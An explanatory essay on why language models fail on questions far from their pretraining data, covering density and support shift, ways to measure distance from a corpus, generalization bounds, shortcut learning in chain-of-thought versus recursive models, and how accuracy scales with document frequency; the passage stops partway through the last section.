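# Why language models fail on questions far from their training data, and how much pretraining coverage matters

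## What counts as a question outside the training data

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict text, using a very large collection of documents (a corpus) made up mostly of web pages, books and computer code. It answers a question by producing words that are likely to follow it. These models tend to do well on questions that resemble their training text and often do worse on questions that do not. The two kinds of question are fairly hard to tell apart, because a question can be close to the training data in one sense and far from it in another.

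In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) sorted some 14,000 questions by whether they could find the answers in the 97 million web documents used to train nanochat, a family of small open models. For the question of when anyone was last on the moon, the corpus contains a page that gives the answer, December 1972. For the question of who plays Gram on *The Young and the Restless*, an American soap opera, none of the hundred documents that their search ranked closest to the question contained the answer, Max Shippee. On questions that people had typed into Google, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) got about 20% right when the corpus held the answer and 0.8% right when it did not.

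When language models fail on such questions, they usually still give an answer. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each date was plausible, and a reader who didn't already know his birthday could not have told from any one answer that it was wrong.

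### The basic terms

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining distribution is the mix of text the model learns from in this stage, including how often each kind of text appears. Developers usually then teach the model more by fine-tuning it on a smaller, more selective set of examples or by a similar method. Facts and documents added this way are called injected data. A question can be close to the injected data but far from the pretraining distribution, or the reverse.

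A model's loss can improve while its accuracy stays the same. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 10%. The loss on that answer falls by half, from 4.6 to 2.3 (in natural logarithms). But if the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 40%, its most probable answer is still wrong, so accuracy does not change.

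A third measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent try, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right one time in twenty therefore has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@50 of about 92%, while a model that never produces the answer scores zero for every k. So pass@k can distinguish an answer the model is unlikely to produce from one it cannot produce, though someone still has to pick the correct answer out of the fifty.

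In-distribution error is the error rate on new questions from the same distribution as the training data. A sum that appears nowhere in the corpus can still be typical of the sums in it. An out-of-distribution question (many papers say "out-of-domain") is one that the training distribution rarely or never produces, and out-of-distribution error is the error rate on such questions. A distribution's support is the set of inputs to which it gives more than zero probability.

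### Density shift and support shift

Questions of a kind that is rare in the training data pose a different problem from questions of a kind that never appears there. Imagine a model that learns addition from a corpus in which 95% of the sums have one or two digits and 5% have three. Say it gets 1% of the short sums wrong and 30% of the three-digit ones. Its in-distribution error is about 2.5%. If the same model is tested on a set with the proportions reversed, its error rises to about 29%, even though the training data included every kind of sum in the test. This is density shift, in which the frequencies change but the support (the set of possible questions) stays the same. A test on five-digit sums is a support shift, since the training distribution never produces them. The error on those sums therefore can't be estimated from the training data by reweighting the known error rates.

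Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, make the same distinction, using the terms density generalization and support generalization, and test both on small artificial programs where they control every training example. The distinction is harder to apply to ordinary language because a corpus is a finite sample, so a question missing from it may just be rare. Whether a question counts as outside the data also depends on the unit one looks at. Each word of the soap-opera question is common enough, but the corpus seems to lack the link between this role and this actor.

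Support shift may hardly occur in practice at the level of single words. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on four corpora and tested them on ten standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). All four corpora contained nearly all of the benchmarks' vocabulary, but they differed in the share of their text made up of those words, which is a density shift.

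### Why the geometric definition fails

An older and tidier definition of "outside" treats each training example as a point in space and takes the convex hull of the points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the points were pins in a flat board, the hull would be the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predictions inside the hull are interpolation and those outside it are extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) adopts this definition. In one dimension it matches common sense. If a model has data on people aged 20 to 60, a prediction for someone aged 80 is extrapolation.

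The convex hull definition is uninformative in high dimensions, because almost every new point falls outside the hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. The theorem concerns N points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions, plus one new point drawn the same way. As d grows, the chance that the new point falls inside the hull of the others goes to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. The threshold is so high because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Points on a circle show the same effect in two dimensions, since none of them lies inside the polygon that the others form.

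Balestriero and colleagues found that the hidden structure in real data mostly does not prevent this problem. Even data that lie along a single curve have it if the curve winds through many dimensions, because the problem depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data. The definition did not work on a trained network's representation of the data either. An image network described each picture in ImageNet, a large photo collection, with 512 numbers. When the researchers kept a random 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

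Image networks still correctly classify many test pictures that fall outside the convex hull of their training data, so being outside the hull cannot be what makes a question hard. The experiments used images and synthetic data, but the argument depends on the number of dimensions. Language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so there is little reason to expect text to behave differently.

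Novelty can still cause failures, but labeling a question as inside or outside the training data gives very little information. We also need to know how far the question lies from the data and in which direction. Direction matters because models can learn shortcuts, which are rules that fit the training data but aren't the intended rules. A well-known image classifier failed on cows standing on a beach because it had learned to rely on the grass behind them. The cows themselves were familiar, and the beach picture was far from the training data only in the feature the model was using. For language models, "extrapolation" is more useful in a narrower sense, as answering under support shift or going beyond the range of some training quantity such as length. For any given question, we would like to know the data coverage around it, meaning how much of the nearby space of possible questions,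 or of their parts, the training data contain, and how densely.

### Measuring distance from a corpus

The simplest approach is to count how often the corpus mentions a name, term or answer, and to treat low counts as distance from the training data. Counts are easy to compute and interpret, but a page can contain the answer string without stating the fact. When Gu and colleagues searched only for answer strings, 73.9% of the Google questions seemed to have their answer in the corpus. The figure fell to 66.2% after a language model checked whether each passage answered the question. For example, one question asked who had won the previous year's women's college basketball title. The answer was South Carolina, but the matching page only recorded some team's loss to South Carolina in October. Counts can also be too low, because a page may state the fact under another name.

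One can also compare whole vocabularies instead of single terms. Kim and colleagues score a corpus by −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the benchmark and P(w) is its frequency in the corpus. The score is low when the corpus often uses the words that the benchmark often uses. For their largest models, the corpus with the lower score gave higher accuracy on all eight benchmarks they compared. Because corpora differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran a more controlled test. They kept only the documents from a single corpus that brought it closest to seven chosen benchmarks, and trained new models on the same amount of text. Accuracy on those benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the score, while four other benchmarks showed no such trend. This is decent evidence that word frequencies matter in themselves. However, the score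 doesn't account for word order or meaning, so a corpus that states a fact can score the same as one that states its opposite in the same words.

*Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) compared several measures of similarity between pretraining and task data with accuracy across a varied set of tasks. The measures included ones based on word sequences, on embeddings and on the model's own predictions. No correlation was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the measures did not agree with each other. Similarity did track accuracy when the task was held fixed and translated into other languages. This is probably partly because tasks differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to familiarity. For example, a model did no better than chance at telling whether a forum post was written before or after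 noon, although the text of the posts was as familiar as in a much easier task. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing corpora on the same benchmark. But differences between tasks do not explain why Yauney and colleagues also found that, within a single task, examples with a close match in the corpus were no easier than the rest. They used models of up to about 7 billion parameters and leave open the possibility that similarity matters more in larger ones.

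A stricter test checks for overlapping word sequences, such as any thirteen words in a row from the question that also appear in the corpus. Developers use such checks to remove test questions from training data. The checks catch copies but miss almost everything else, so a question can share no long phrase with the corpus and still closely resemble something in it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the open training data of the Olmo 3 model for "semantic duplicates", items so similar in substance to a test problem that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

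Embeddings are meant to measure how far a text is from the training corpus. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a text's distance from the corpus as its distance from the nearest document, which is the minimum of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) over all documents d, where φ is the embedding and y is the text. The researchers apply this to text that models write, but the same calculation works for questions. It needs a lot of storage, and even for the small SmolLM models the embeddings and search indices took up about 20 terabytes. Search systems of this kind also favour short documents and information near the start of a document, so the researchers correct each score by dividing it by the typical score of human-written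 text that was not in the corpus.

Even a good embedding mostly measures topic. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60–85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, but almost none were among the least similar of their closest matches. When they fine-tuned a model on corpus items that were similar to the test problems but not duplicates, its scores did not improve.

A question's distance from a training set can be informative when that set is small and known. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), ten models were fine-tuned to predict their own accuracy. On test questions similar to at least one fine-tuning question, their confidence tracked their accuracy. On questions unlike any of them, it tracked how consistent their answers were across repeated attempts, and a model can be consistently wrong. But this is distance from the fine-tuning set, which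 fits on one disk, rather than from the pretraining data.

The remaining method needs no corpus. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token, and perplexity is the exponential of its average over a text:

PPL(u) = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

If a model has learned its training distribution reasonably well, text with high perplexity, meaning text to which the model assigns low probability, should have been rare in training. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* using OLMo, whose corpus is public, and found that perplexity correlated strongly with counts of word sequences in the corpus. They then moved statements away from the training data by adding typos, translating them or rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. As perplexity rose, true statements became harder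 to distinguish from false ones using the model's internal activity.

Surprisal responds to wording at least as much as to content. A misspelt question about the moon landings scores as remote, whereas the soap-opera question is a short, well-formed sentence about a famous programme and would probably score as familiar. The measure also fails on whole datasets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), a model trained to summarise one collection of news articles gave lower perplexity to a different collection than to its own. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes a similar finding from 2019, that some image models gave higher likelihood to pictures from outside their training distribution. Perplexity is a usable proxy when comparing versions of the same statement, but it is a weak general test of whether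 a question is out-of-distribution.

### When nobody outside can see the corpus

Counts, overlap and nearest neighbours all require the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. Releasing a model's parameters does not solve this. DeepSeek and Alibaba both let anyone download theirs, and they scored 32 and 26. Voigt and colleagues conclude that without the pretraining data nobody can measure how far outside the distribution a new test item lies. Outsiders can only use surprisal, if the developer reveals token probabilities,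 or substitute corpora that they hope resemble the training data.

A common way to avoid the problem is to write the test after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. This prevents the model from having copied the test questions, but they can still be of a familiar kind. The clearest measurement of this difference comes from time-series forecasting models, which continue sequences of numbers such as temperatures or exchange rates. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested thirteen forecasting methods, six of them pretrained models, only on observations from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model in the comparison. The pretrained models had their biggest advantage on weekly counts of visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best one's error was 28% lower than that of the best classical method. Wikipedia page visits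 up to late 2023 also make up most of the pretraining data of one model family, TimesFM.

Pretrained models may simply be well suited to page-visit data. To check, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the pretrained families with each other on identical series, so that the difficulty of the series could not explain a gap. TimesFM ranked on average 0.53 places ahead of another family, Chronos, on the Wikipedia series, and only 0.09 places ahead on everything else. The effect is modest, and the researchers call it an association because TimesFM might be better at Wikipedia traffic for some other reason.

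The same is plausibly true of language models, though this is an inference from the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data. A programming problem that someone writes next month may well need the same method as dozens of older problems, whereas a question about next month's news depends on a fact that is missing from the corpus. A test's date can therefore show that the model was not trained on these exact questions, but not how many similar questions it was trained on.

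## Why low error on familiar questions does not guarantee low error elsewhere

A rule that fits many training examples will probably also work on new examples of the same sort. This has been proved for a simple kind of learner, with an explicit limit on the error rate. But the proof assumes that the new questions come from the same distribution as the training data. When they don't, the limit is weaker, and if the training data never contain such questions, the proof gives no limit at all.

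### The guarantee for familiar questions

Imagine a learner that considers every possible rule for answering questions, throws out any rule that gets a training example wrong, and picks the one with the shortest description among those that remain. Short rules are scarce, since at most 2^k rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the standard guarantee for this learner. Suppose that some rule of L bits answers every question correctly, and that the learner sees n examples drawn independently from one distribution. Then, except with probability d, its error rate on new questions from that distribution is at most

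(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n

For a rule of L = 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and a failure probability of d = 0.05, L ln 2 is about 693 and ln(1/d) is about 3. Dividing their sum by 100,000 gives a bound of about 0.7%. Lowering d to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.71%.

The proof starts with one wrong rule with error rate p. The rule gets a random example right with probability 1 − p, so it fits all n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). A rule with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of fitting 100 examples, but only about a 1 in 10^436 chance of fitting 100,000.

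One of the many wrong rules might fit the data by luck. But only about 10^301 rules have descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, so the chance that any of them has an error rate of 1% or more and still fits is below 1 in 10^134. The full proof covers all lengths at once by setting a maximum error rate of (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/d))/n for each rule h, of length |h| bits. A rule that exceeds its maximum fits the data with probability at most d × 2^(−|h|). These probabilities add up to at most d, because the descriptions form a code in which the sum of 2^(−|h|) over all rules is at most 1. The rule that the learner picks fits the data, and it has at most L bits because the correct rule was also available.

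The first step assumes that training examples and new questions come from the same distribution, so p is both the chance that a training example exposes the rule's mistakes and the chance that a new question does. If the new questions come from a different distribution, the two chances can differ, and the training data limit only the first. A rule that is wrong only about questions that never come up in training has p = 0 in training, so it will fit any amount of training data.

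Considering a very broad set of rules weakens the guarantee only slightly. Making the set a million times larger adds about 20 bits to the description, which raises the bound in the example above by about 0.014 percentage points. This is part of why general-purpose models work so well on familiar questions even though nobody built the right structure into them.

The theory fits real networks only loosely. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves a similar guarantee for the neural network with the shortest description that fits data from a short program, but ordinary training adjusts parameters step by step and may not find that network. Counting every parameter also makes the bound very weak. A network with ten million 16-bit parameters takes 160 million bits to describe, so the bound on its error only falls below 100% after about 111 million examples. The formula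 is more useful for explaining why error falls with more data than for predicting a particular model's error rate.

### When the mix of questions changes

Under density shift, the in-distribution error still limits the error on the test. Let P(x) be the frequency of question x in training, Q(x) its frequency in the test, and e(x) the model's error rate on it. Then

test error = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] P(x) e(x) ≤ R × Σ P(x) e(x)

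where R is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), and the last sum is the in-distribution error. In the earlier addition example, three-digit sums went from 5% of the questions to 95%, so R is 19. The in-distribution error was about 2.5%, which gives a limit of 47%. The actual error was 29%.

The error can reach this limit exactly. Suppose that a model is wrong on every question about one topic, which makes up 1% of its training data, and right on everything else. Its average error on the training data is 1%. If half of the test questions are about that topic, R is 50 and the error is 50%. If all of them are, R is 100 and the error is 100%. The 1% average would not reveal this problem, because a model that makes occasional mistakes on every topic could have the same average.

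We can also calculate the limit by counting the examples about this topic, which would be about 1,000 of the 100,000 training examples in the earlier calculation. Using 1,000 in the guarantee instead of 100,000 gives a limit of 70% for the topic, 100 times the original 0.7%. The guarantee for a topic therefore depends on how many examples of that topic are in the training data, and it can be very weak even when the corpus is large.

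The largest ratio may come from a single very rare question, which makes R a pessimistic measure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a 2009 bound that uses an average of the ratio instead. In one version, the test error is at most the square root of the product of the in-distribution error and the average ratio over the test questions. With a 1% error and an average ratio of 4, this allows a test error of up to 20%, whereas a largest ratio of 4 would allow only 4%.

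### When the training data never contain such questions

Under support shift, P(x) is zero for some test questions, so the ratio is infinite and the bound no longer applies. If only a small share of the test lies outside the support, those questions can raise the error by at most that share. The learning method in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) relies on this share being small. If the whole test lies outside the support, there is no limit on the error without further assumptions.

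*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a small example. Each question is a point in a square centred on zero, and the correct answer is "yes" if the point is in the top half. All the training points are in the top-left and bottom-right quarters. The rule "yes if the point is in the left half" also fits these points perfectly, but it is wrong everywhere in the other two quarters.

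Neither more training data from the same two quarters nor a better learning algorithm would help, because the two rules agree on every point in those quarters and are equally simple. The survey includes a stronger result, which Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. Even if the same rule gives the correct answers in training and in the test, and some available rule does well on both, there are cases where every learner has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. This holds for any number of training examples, and even if the learner is given the test questions without their answers.

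### How a preference for simple rules can select a shortcut

In the square, the learner has to choose between two equally simple rules. It is worse off if the wrong rule is simpler. Yang and colleagues call the wrong rule a "shortcut" only when its description is shorter than the intended rule's. A learner that picks the shortest rule that fits the training data will never pick the intended rule if a shortcut is available.

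One of their examples is recognising strings that consist of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Suppose the training data are all strings of up to four characters. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so the rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" fits the data perfectly. This rule may well be shorter than one that counts the 0s and 1s, but it rejects 000111 and every longer correct string.

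A shortcut can also be a sensible general rule rather than a list of memorised answers. In another example, the task is to tell whether two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. During training, the two points are on separate rings in every negative example, so checking whether they are connected is enough. This rule fails when a test includes two neighbouring points on the same ring, because they are connected but not opposite.

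A preference for simple functions also favours ignoring any input that did not vary in training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves this for a measure of simplicity based on polynomial degree. If a function fits the training data but depends on an input that was constant throughout training, replacing that input with the constant gives a simpler function that still fits. A model that has only seen additions of numbers with up to three digits has the same problem, because the thousands digit of each number was always zero or missing.

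The in-distribution guarantee does not show whether the learner picked the intended rule or a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar questions. The guarantee is stronger for shorter rules, so a shortcut that is shorter than the intended rule gets a stronger guarantee. If a 100-bit shortcut fits the 100,000 examples, the guaranteed maximum error rate falls from 0.7% for the intended rule to 0.07% for the shortcut.

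### Recursive models and chain-of-thought

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each new token can depend on everything written so far. Yang and colleagues compared this with recursive models, which start a new, empty context for each subproblem, solve it with the same parameters, and pass back only the answer. Both kinds of model evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. A recursive model opens a context for square(double(2)), which opens another for double(2). The inner context returns 4, the outer one returns 6 (the last digit of 16), and the final answer is 7. The chain-of-thought model trained on the same steps written as one long text, or trace.

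On questions drawn from the training distribution, recursive and chain-of-thought models should have similar error. The researchers prove that a chain-of-thought network can compute which part of the trace a recursive model would see and then apply the same rule. This requires a fixed number of extra layers and at most a constant multiple of the parameters, so the error guarantee changes only by a constant factor. In their experiments, recursive models needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy, but chain-of-thought models caught up once they had enough data.

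The main theorem applies when the chain-of-thought rule is a shortcut, meaning that it fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. For at least one training example, such a rule is right when given the full trace but wrong when given the subproblem alone. If removing the rest of the trace never changed its answers, the rule would still fit the data using only the subproblems, so it could not be shorter than every rule that does this. The rule therefore fails on a subproblem from the training data once the rest of the trace is removed. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular task has such a shortcut.

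To test whether models take shortcuts, the researchers built some into the training data. In one case, every expression had the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z was a long calculation with the result z. In training, they chose Y so that the final answer always equalled z, which meant a model could skip the last steps and copy z from earlier in the trace. For example, if z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which becomes 1, and adding Y = 2 gives 3 again. At test time, Y was random. With Y = 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that copies z would still answer 3.

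Both models got 100% right on new expressions of the kind they were trained on. On the altered expressions, the recursive model got 87.3% right and the chain-of-thought model got 7.0%. The chain-of-thought model's answer equaled z in 92.7% of cases, so it was clearly copying z. The recursive model could not do this because its outer context contained only the last digit of z⁴, and several values of z share that digit.

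The other planted shortcuts gave similar results. One task asked whether a sum was even, and in training the answer's position in the trace, even or odd, determined whether it was "yes" or "no". When the researchers reversed this link, the chain-of-thought model got 9.7% right, far below the 50% that guessing would give. The recursive model got 99.7%. Across all six types of shortcut, the chain-of-thought models scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive models between 86.0% and 99.7%. These experiments are good evidence that a small model will follow a shortcut that works perfectly in training, but they didn't measure how common such shortcuts are in ordinary text.

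In a separate experiment without planted shortcuts, the models trained on traces of up to 595 tokens and were then tested on longer ones:

| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive model | Chain-of-thought model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.0–1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5–2.0 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.0–2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5–3.0 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
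| 3.0–5.0 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5.0 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

On traces twice as long as any in training, the chain-of-thought model did about as well as guessing a digit at random. The recursive model could handle much longer traces, probably because a long trace is mostly made up of short subproblems like those it had seen. Its accuracy on the longest traces rose from 76.4% to 85.0% when the researchers left out expressions that needed a longer single context than any in training.

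Shortcuts may not explain the collapse on longer traces. The models used learned absolute positions, with a separate set of parameters for each position in the text. The chain-of-thought model had little or no training on the later positions that long traces require, whereas the recursive model restarted at the first position in each new context. This difference alone could account for much of the gap between them. The planted shortcuts are more convincing evidence because the wrong answers matched those the shortcut would give.

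The models were also tiny by current standards, with about 10.65 million parameters, and they trained only on these expressions, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to large language models. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested a different method with the same name, in which an existing model calls itself on parts of a long prompt. On a simple retrieval task, DeepSeek v3.2 was 100% accurate without the method, 85% with one level of recursion and 70% with two. On a harder task, one level raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6% to 60%. These models had not gone through the training that Yang and colleagues studied, so the results don't contradict theirs, but they do show that isolating subproblems doesn't always improve accuracy.

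### Whether covering the right rule is enough

Yang and colleagues conclude that being able to represent the correct rule is not enough for a model to reason outside its training data. They call this ability "covering" the rule, which is different from data coverage, or which questions the training set includes. Their chain-of-thought models could represent the correct rule but still learned the wrong one, so the conclusion is right for a fixed training set.

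With the right training data, though, a learner can find a rule that also works on unfamiliar questions. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies a learner that picks the simplest rule that fits every string up to some length. Its clearest result concerns finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time and have a fixed number of states. If the correct automaton has c states, training on all strings of up to 2c − 2 characters is enough for the learner to be right on strings of every length, because any wrong automaton that fits those strings is more complex than the correct one. For ten states and a two-character alphabet, that means training on all 524,287 strings of up to 18 characters.

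The required length grows quickly for more complex rules. For one class of functions related to two-layer transformers (the type of network behind most language models), Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound that is a power of the rule's numerical precision, with an exponent that grows with the number of attention heads. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, the learner eventually succeeds, but no computable formula gives a sufficient length in terms of the size of the grammar. The task of matching 0s and 1s belongs to this class.

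The same reasoning suggests countering planted shortcuts by including training examples where they fail. If copying gives the wrong answer in 1% of examples, the chance that it fits all of 1,000 random examples is about 0.004%. A learner could still combine the shortcut with a list of exceptions, but the list grows with each new exception, and eventually the intended rule is shorter than the combination. This argument assumes an ideal learner, and a real network might need many more such examples.

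The recursive models also depended on data coverage. Yang and colleagues prove that a recursive model which fits its training data will be right on any new trace made up of contexts it has already seen, but the proof does not extend to new kinds of subproblem. Apparent extrapolation to longer traces is therefore partly the reuse of familiar pieces, which the training data must contain.

### What extra assumptions can buy

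When the data cannot settle which rule is right, an assumption has to. One option is to narrow the set of possible rules. If we know that a relationship is a straight line, data on people aged 20 to 60 also tell us about someone aged 80. Johansson and colleagues give a general version of this idea, which also comes from Ben-David and colleagues:

test error ≤ in-distribution error + D + λ

Here λ is the lowest sum of training and test error rates that any single rule in the set achieves. D is the largest change between the training and test distributions in how often two of these rules disagree. In the square example, the "top half" and "left half" rules never disagree in training and always disagree in the test, so D is 100% and the bound is useless. Adding more rules to the set can only increase D. Making the set a million times larger adds about 20 bits to the complexity term in the in-distribution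 bound, but outside the support it can remove the guarantee altogether. Language models can represent an enormous range of rules, so this bound is of little use for them.

Another option is to assume that some of the input is irrelevant and make the model's answer independent of it. Recursive models do this by hiding everything outside the current subproblem. This works if the assumption is true and the hidden part contains the shortcut. In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues found that recursive models could fail when the visible context did not contain enough information to determine the answer. They also found that these models could learn the same shortcut as chain-of-thought models when they could work out the hidden value from the visible context.

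Training on perturbed inputs is a less strict way to get invariance. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly insert synonyms into the preceding text, during both training and use, and have the model predict the next token from the altered version. They call a set of models "extrapolable" if any two that agree on all the training text also agree on everything else. In their strongest theorem, they prove that perturbation can make a set of models extrapolable if every unseen text, once perturbed, has exactly the same distribution as some perturbed training text.

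This assumption is very demanding, and models that agree can still be wrong. If perturbation makes an unseen question indistinguishable from a familiar one, the model has to treat them the same way. That helps if the unseen question is a paraphrase. But if perturbation turned a question about the capital of Austria into one about the capital of Australia, all the models would agree on the wrong answer.

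A weaker theorem needs no such assumption, but it requires heavy perturbation. Suppose each token is randomly replaced with probability β. For a text that differs from the training data in m tokens, the theorem limits the disagreement between models to 2(1 − β)m, out of a maximum of 1. Even for one changed token, this limit is only informative if β is above 50%. In their experiments on real text, the researchers used a perturbation intensity of 0.025. They inserted words instead of replacing them, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the theorem seems unlikely to explain the results.

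Those experiments used three small models trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The main measure was Mauve, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human writing. On web pages from outside Wikipedia, perturbation raised OPT-125M's score from 0.44 to 0.56 and GPT-2's from 0.47 to 0.57. However, GPT-2's score rose more on Wikipedia text, from 0.74 to 0.89, so the benefit was not specific to unfamiliar text. Perturbing only during training, or only during use, gave no significant improvement.

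The follow-up, *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* by Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026), replaces random synonyms with small changes to the numbers that represent each token, and trains a second network to choose those changes. This greatly reduced perplexity on unfamiliar text. OPT's perplexity fell from 604 to 235 on German text and from 602 to 289 on computer code, compared with a drop from 145 to 129 on Wikipedia. However, OPT's Mauve score on Wikipedia worsened from 0.77 to 0.62, and the other two models' scores there also fell.

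The second paper's results also weaken the case for the first. When Cen, Gu and colleagues reran the synonym method, it had higher perplexity than ordinary training in 17 of 18 comparisons. Its Mauve score on web pages was almost the same as without perturbation (0.34 against 0.33 for OPT, and 0.45 against 0.47 for GPT-Neo). The new method's learned perturbations may not be essential either. For GPT-Neo, random noise gave a perplexity of 68 on web pages, against 66 for the new method, and gave slightly better results than the new method on code.

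These tests also probably did not measure extrapolation beyond the pretraining data. Another of the models, Qwen3, had a perplexity of 40 on computer code after ordinary training on WikiText-2, compared with 97 on Wikipedia itself. A model trained only on Wikipedia articles could not do this, so Qwen3 must have already learned from a lot of code. The test code was therefore almost certainly within the pretraining distribution, even though it was not in the fine-tuning data. Perturbation may have helped the models keep what they already knew while they trained on a narrow set of articles, which is useful but does not require them to answer anything that pretraining left out.

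## How accuracy depends on how often the training data mention a subject

If the guarantee for a topic depends on how many training examples concern it, models should do worse on subjects that their training data rarely mention. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by counting the documents that mention a subject in the corpora of open models. They have mostly confirmed it, and found that the benefit of each extra document shrinks quickly. More recent work suggests that the strongest models have stored many rare facts but often fail to produce them when asked.

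### Linking a question to its documents

The usual method for measuring this comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). It starts with entity linking, in which software finds the people, places and things named in a text and matches each one to an entry in a reference database. The researchers ran this on five text collections totalling 2.1 terabytes, and on the test questions and their answers. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the software identifies Dante Alighieri and the answer, Florence. The researchers then counted the documents that mention both, grouped the questions by that count (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), and plotted the average accuracy of each group.

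A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. So if a question has ten "relevant documents", perhaps three answer it. Counting the documents that mention one name, whether or not they mention the other, predicts accuracy less well. Those counts track accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two names appear together in fewer than five documents.

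The method discards questions with no matching documents, on the assumption that the linking software made a mistake. Its results therefore cover facts that are rare in the corpus (density shift), but not facts that are missing from it.

### What ten times as many documents buys

The first of these studies, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, was about arithmetic. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text, and tested GPT-J-6B, a model trained on it. Given two worked examples, the model got 35.9% of multiplication questions right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. For addition, the model got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points.

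Even the "rare" numbers in this test appeared millions of times in the Pile. Difficulty may explain part of the accuracy gap, since round numbers such as 10 and 20 are probably both common and easy to multiply. But 23 and 24 look about equally hard, and the model's accuracy on them still differed by more than 20 points.

Kandpal and colleagues found a more regular pattern for factual questions. They tested BLOOM, a family of open models, on a set of quiz questions called TriviaQA. The accuracy of the largest model, with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. That is about 30 points over three tenfold increases, or 10 points for each. For n documents, this gives roughly

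accuracy ≈ 15% + 10% × log₁₀(n)

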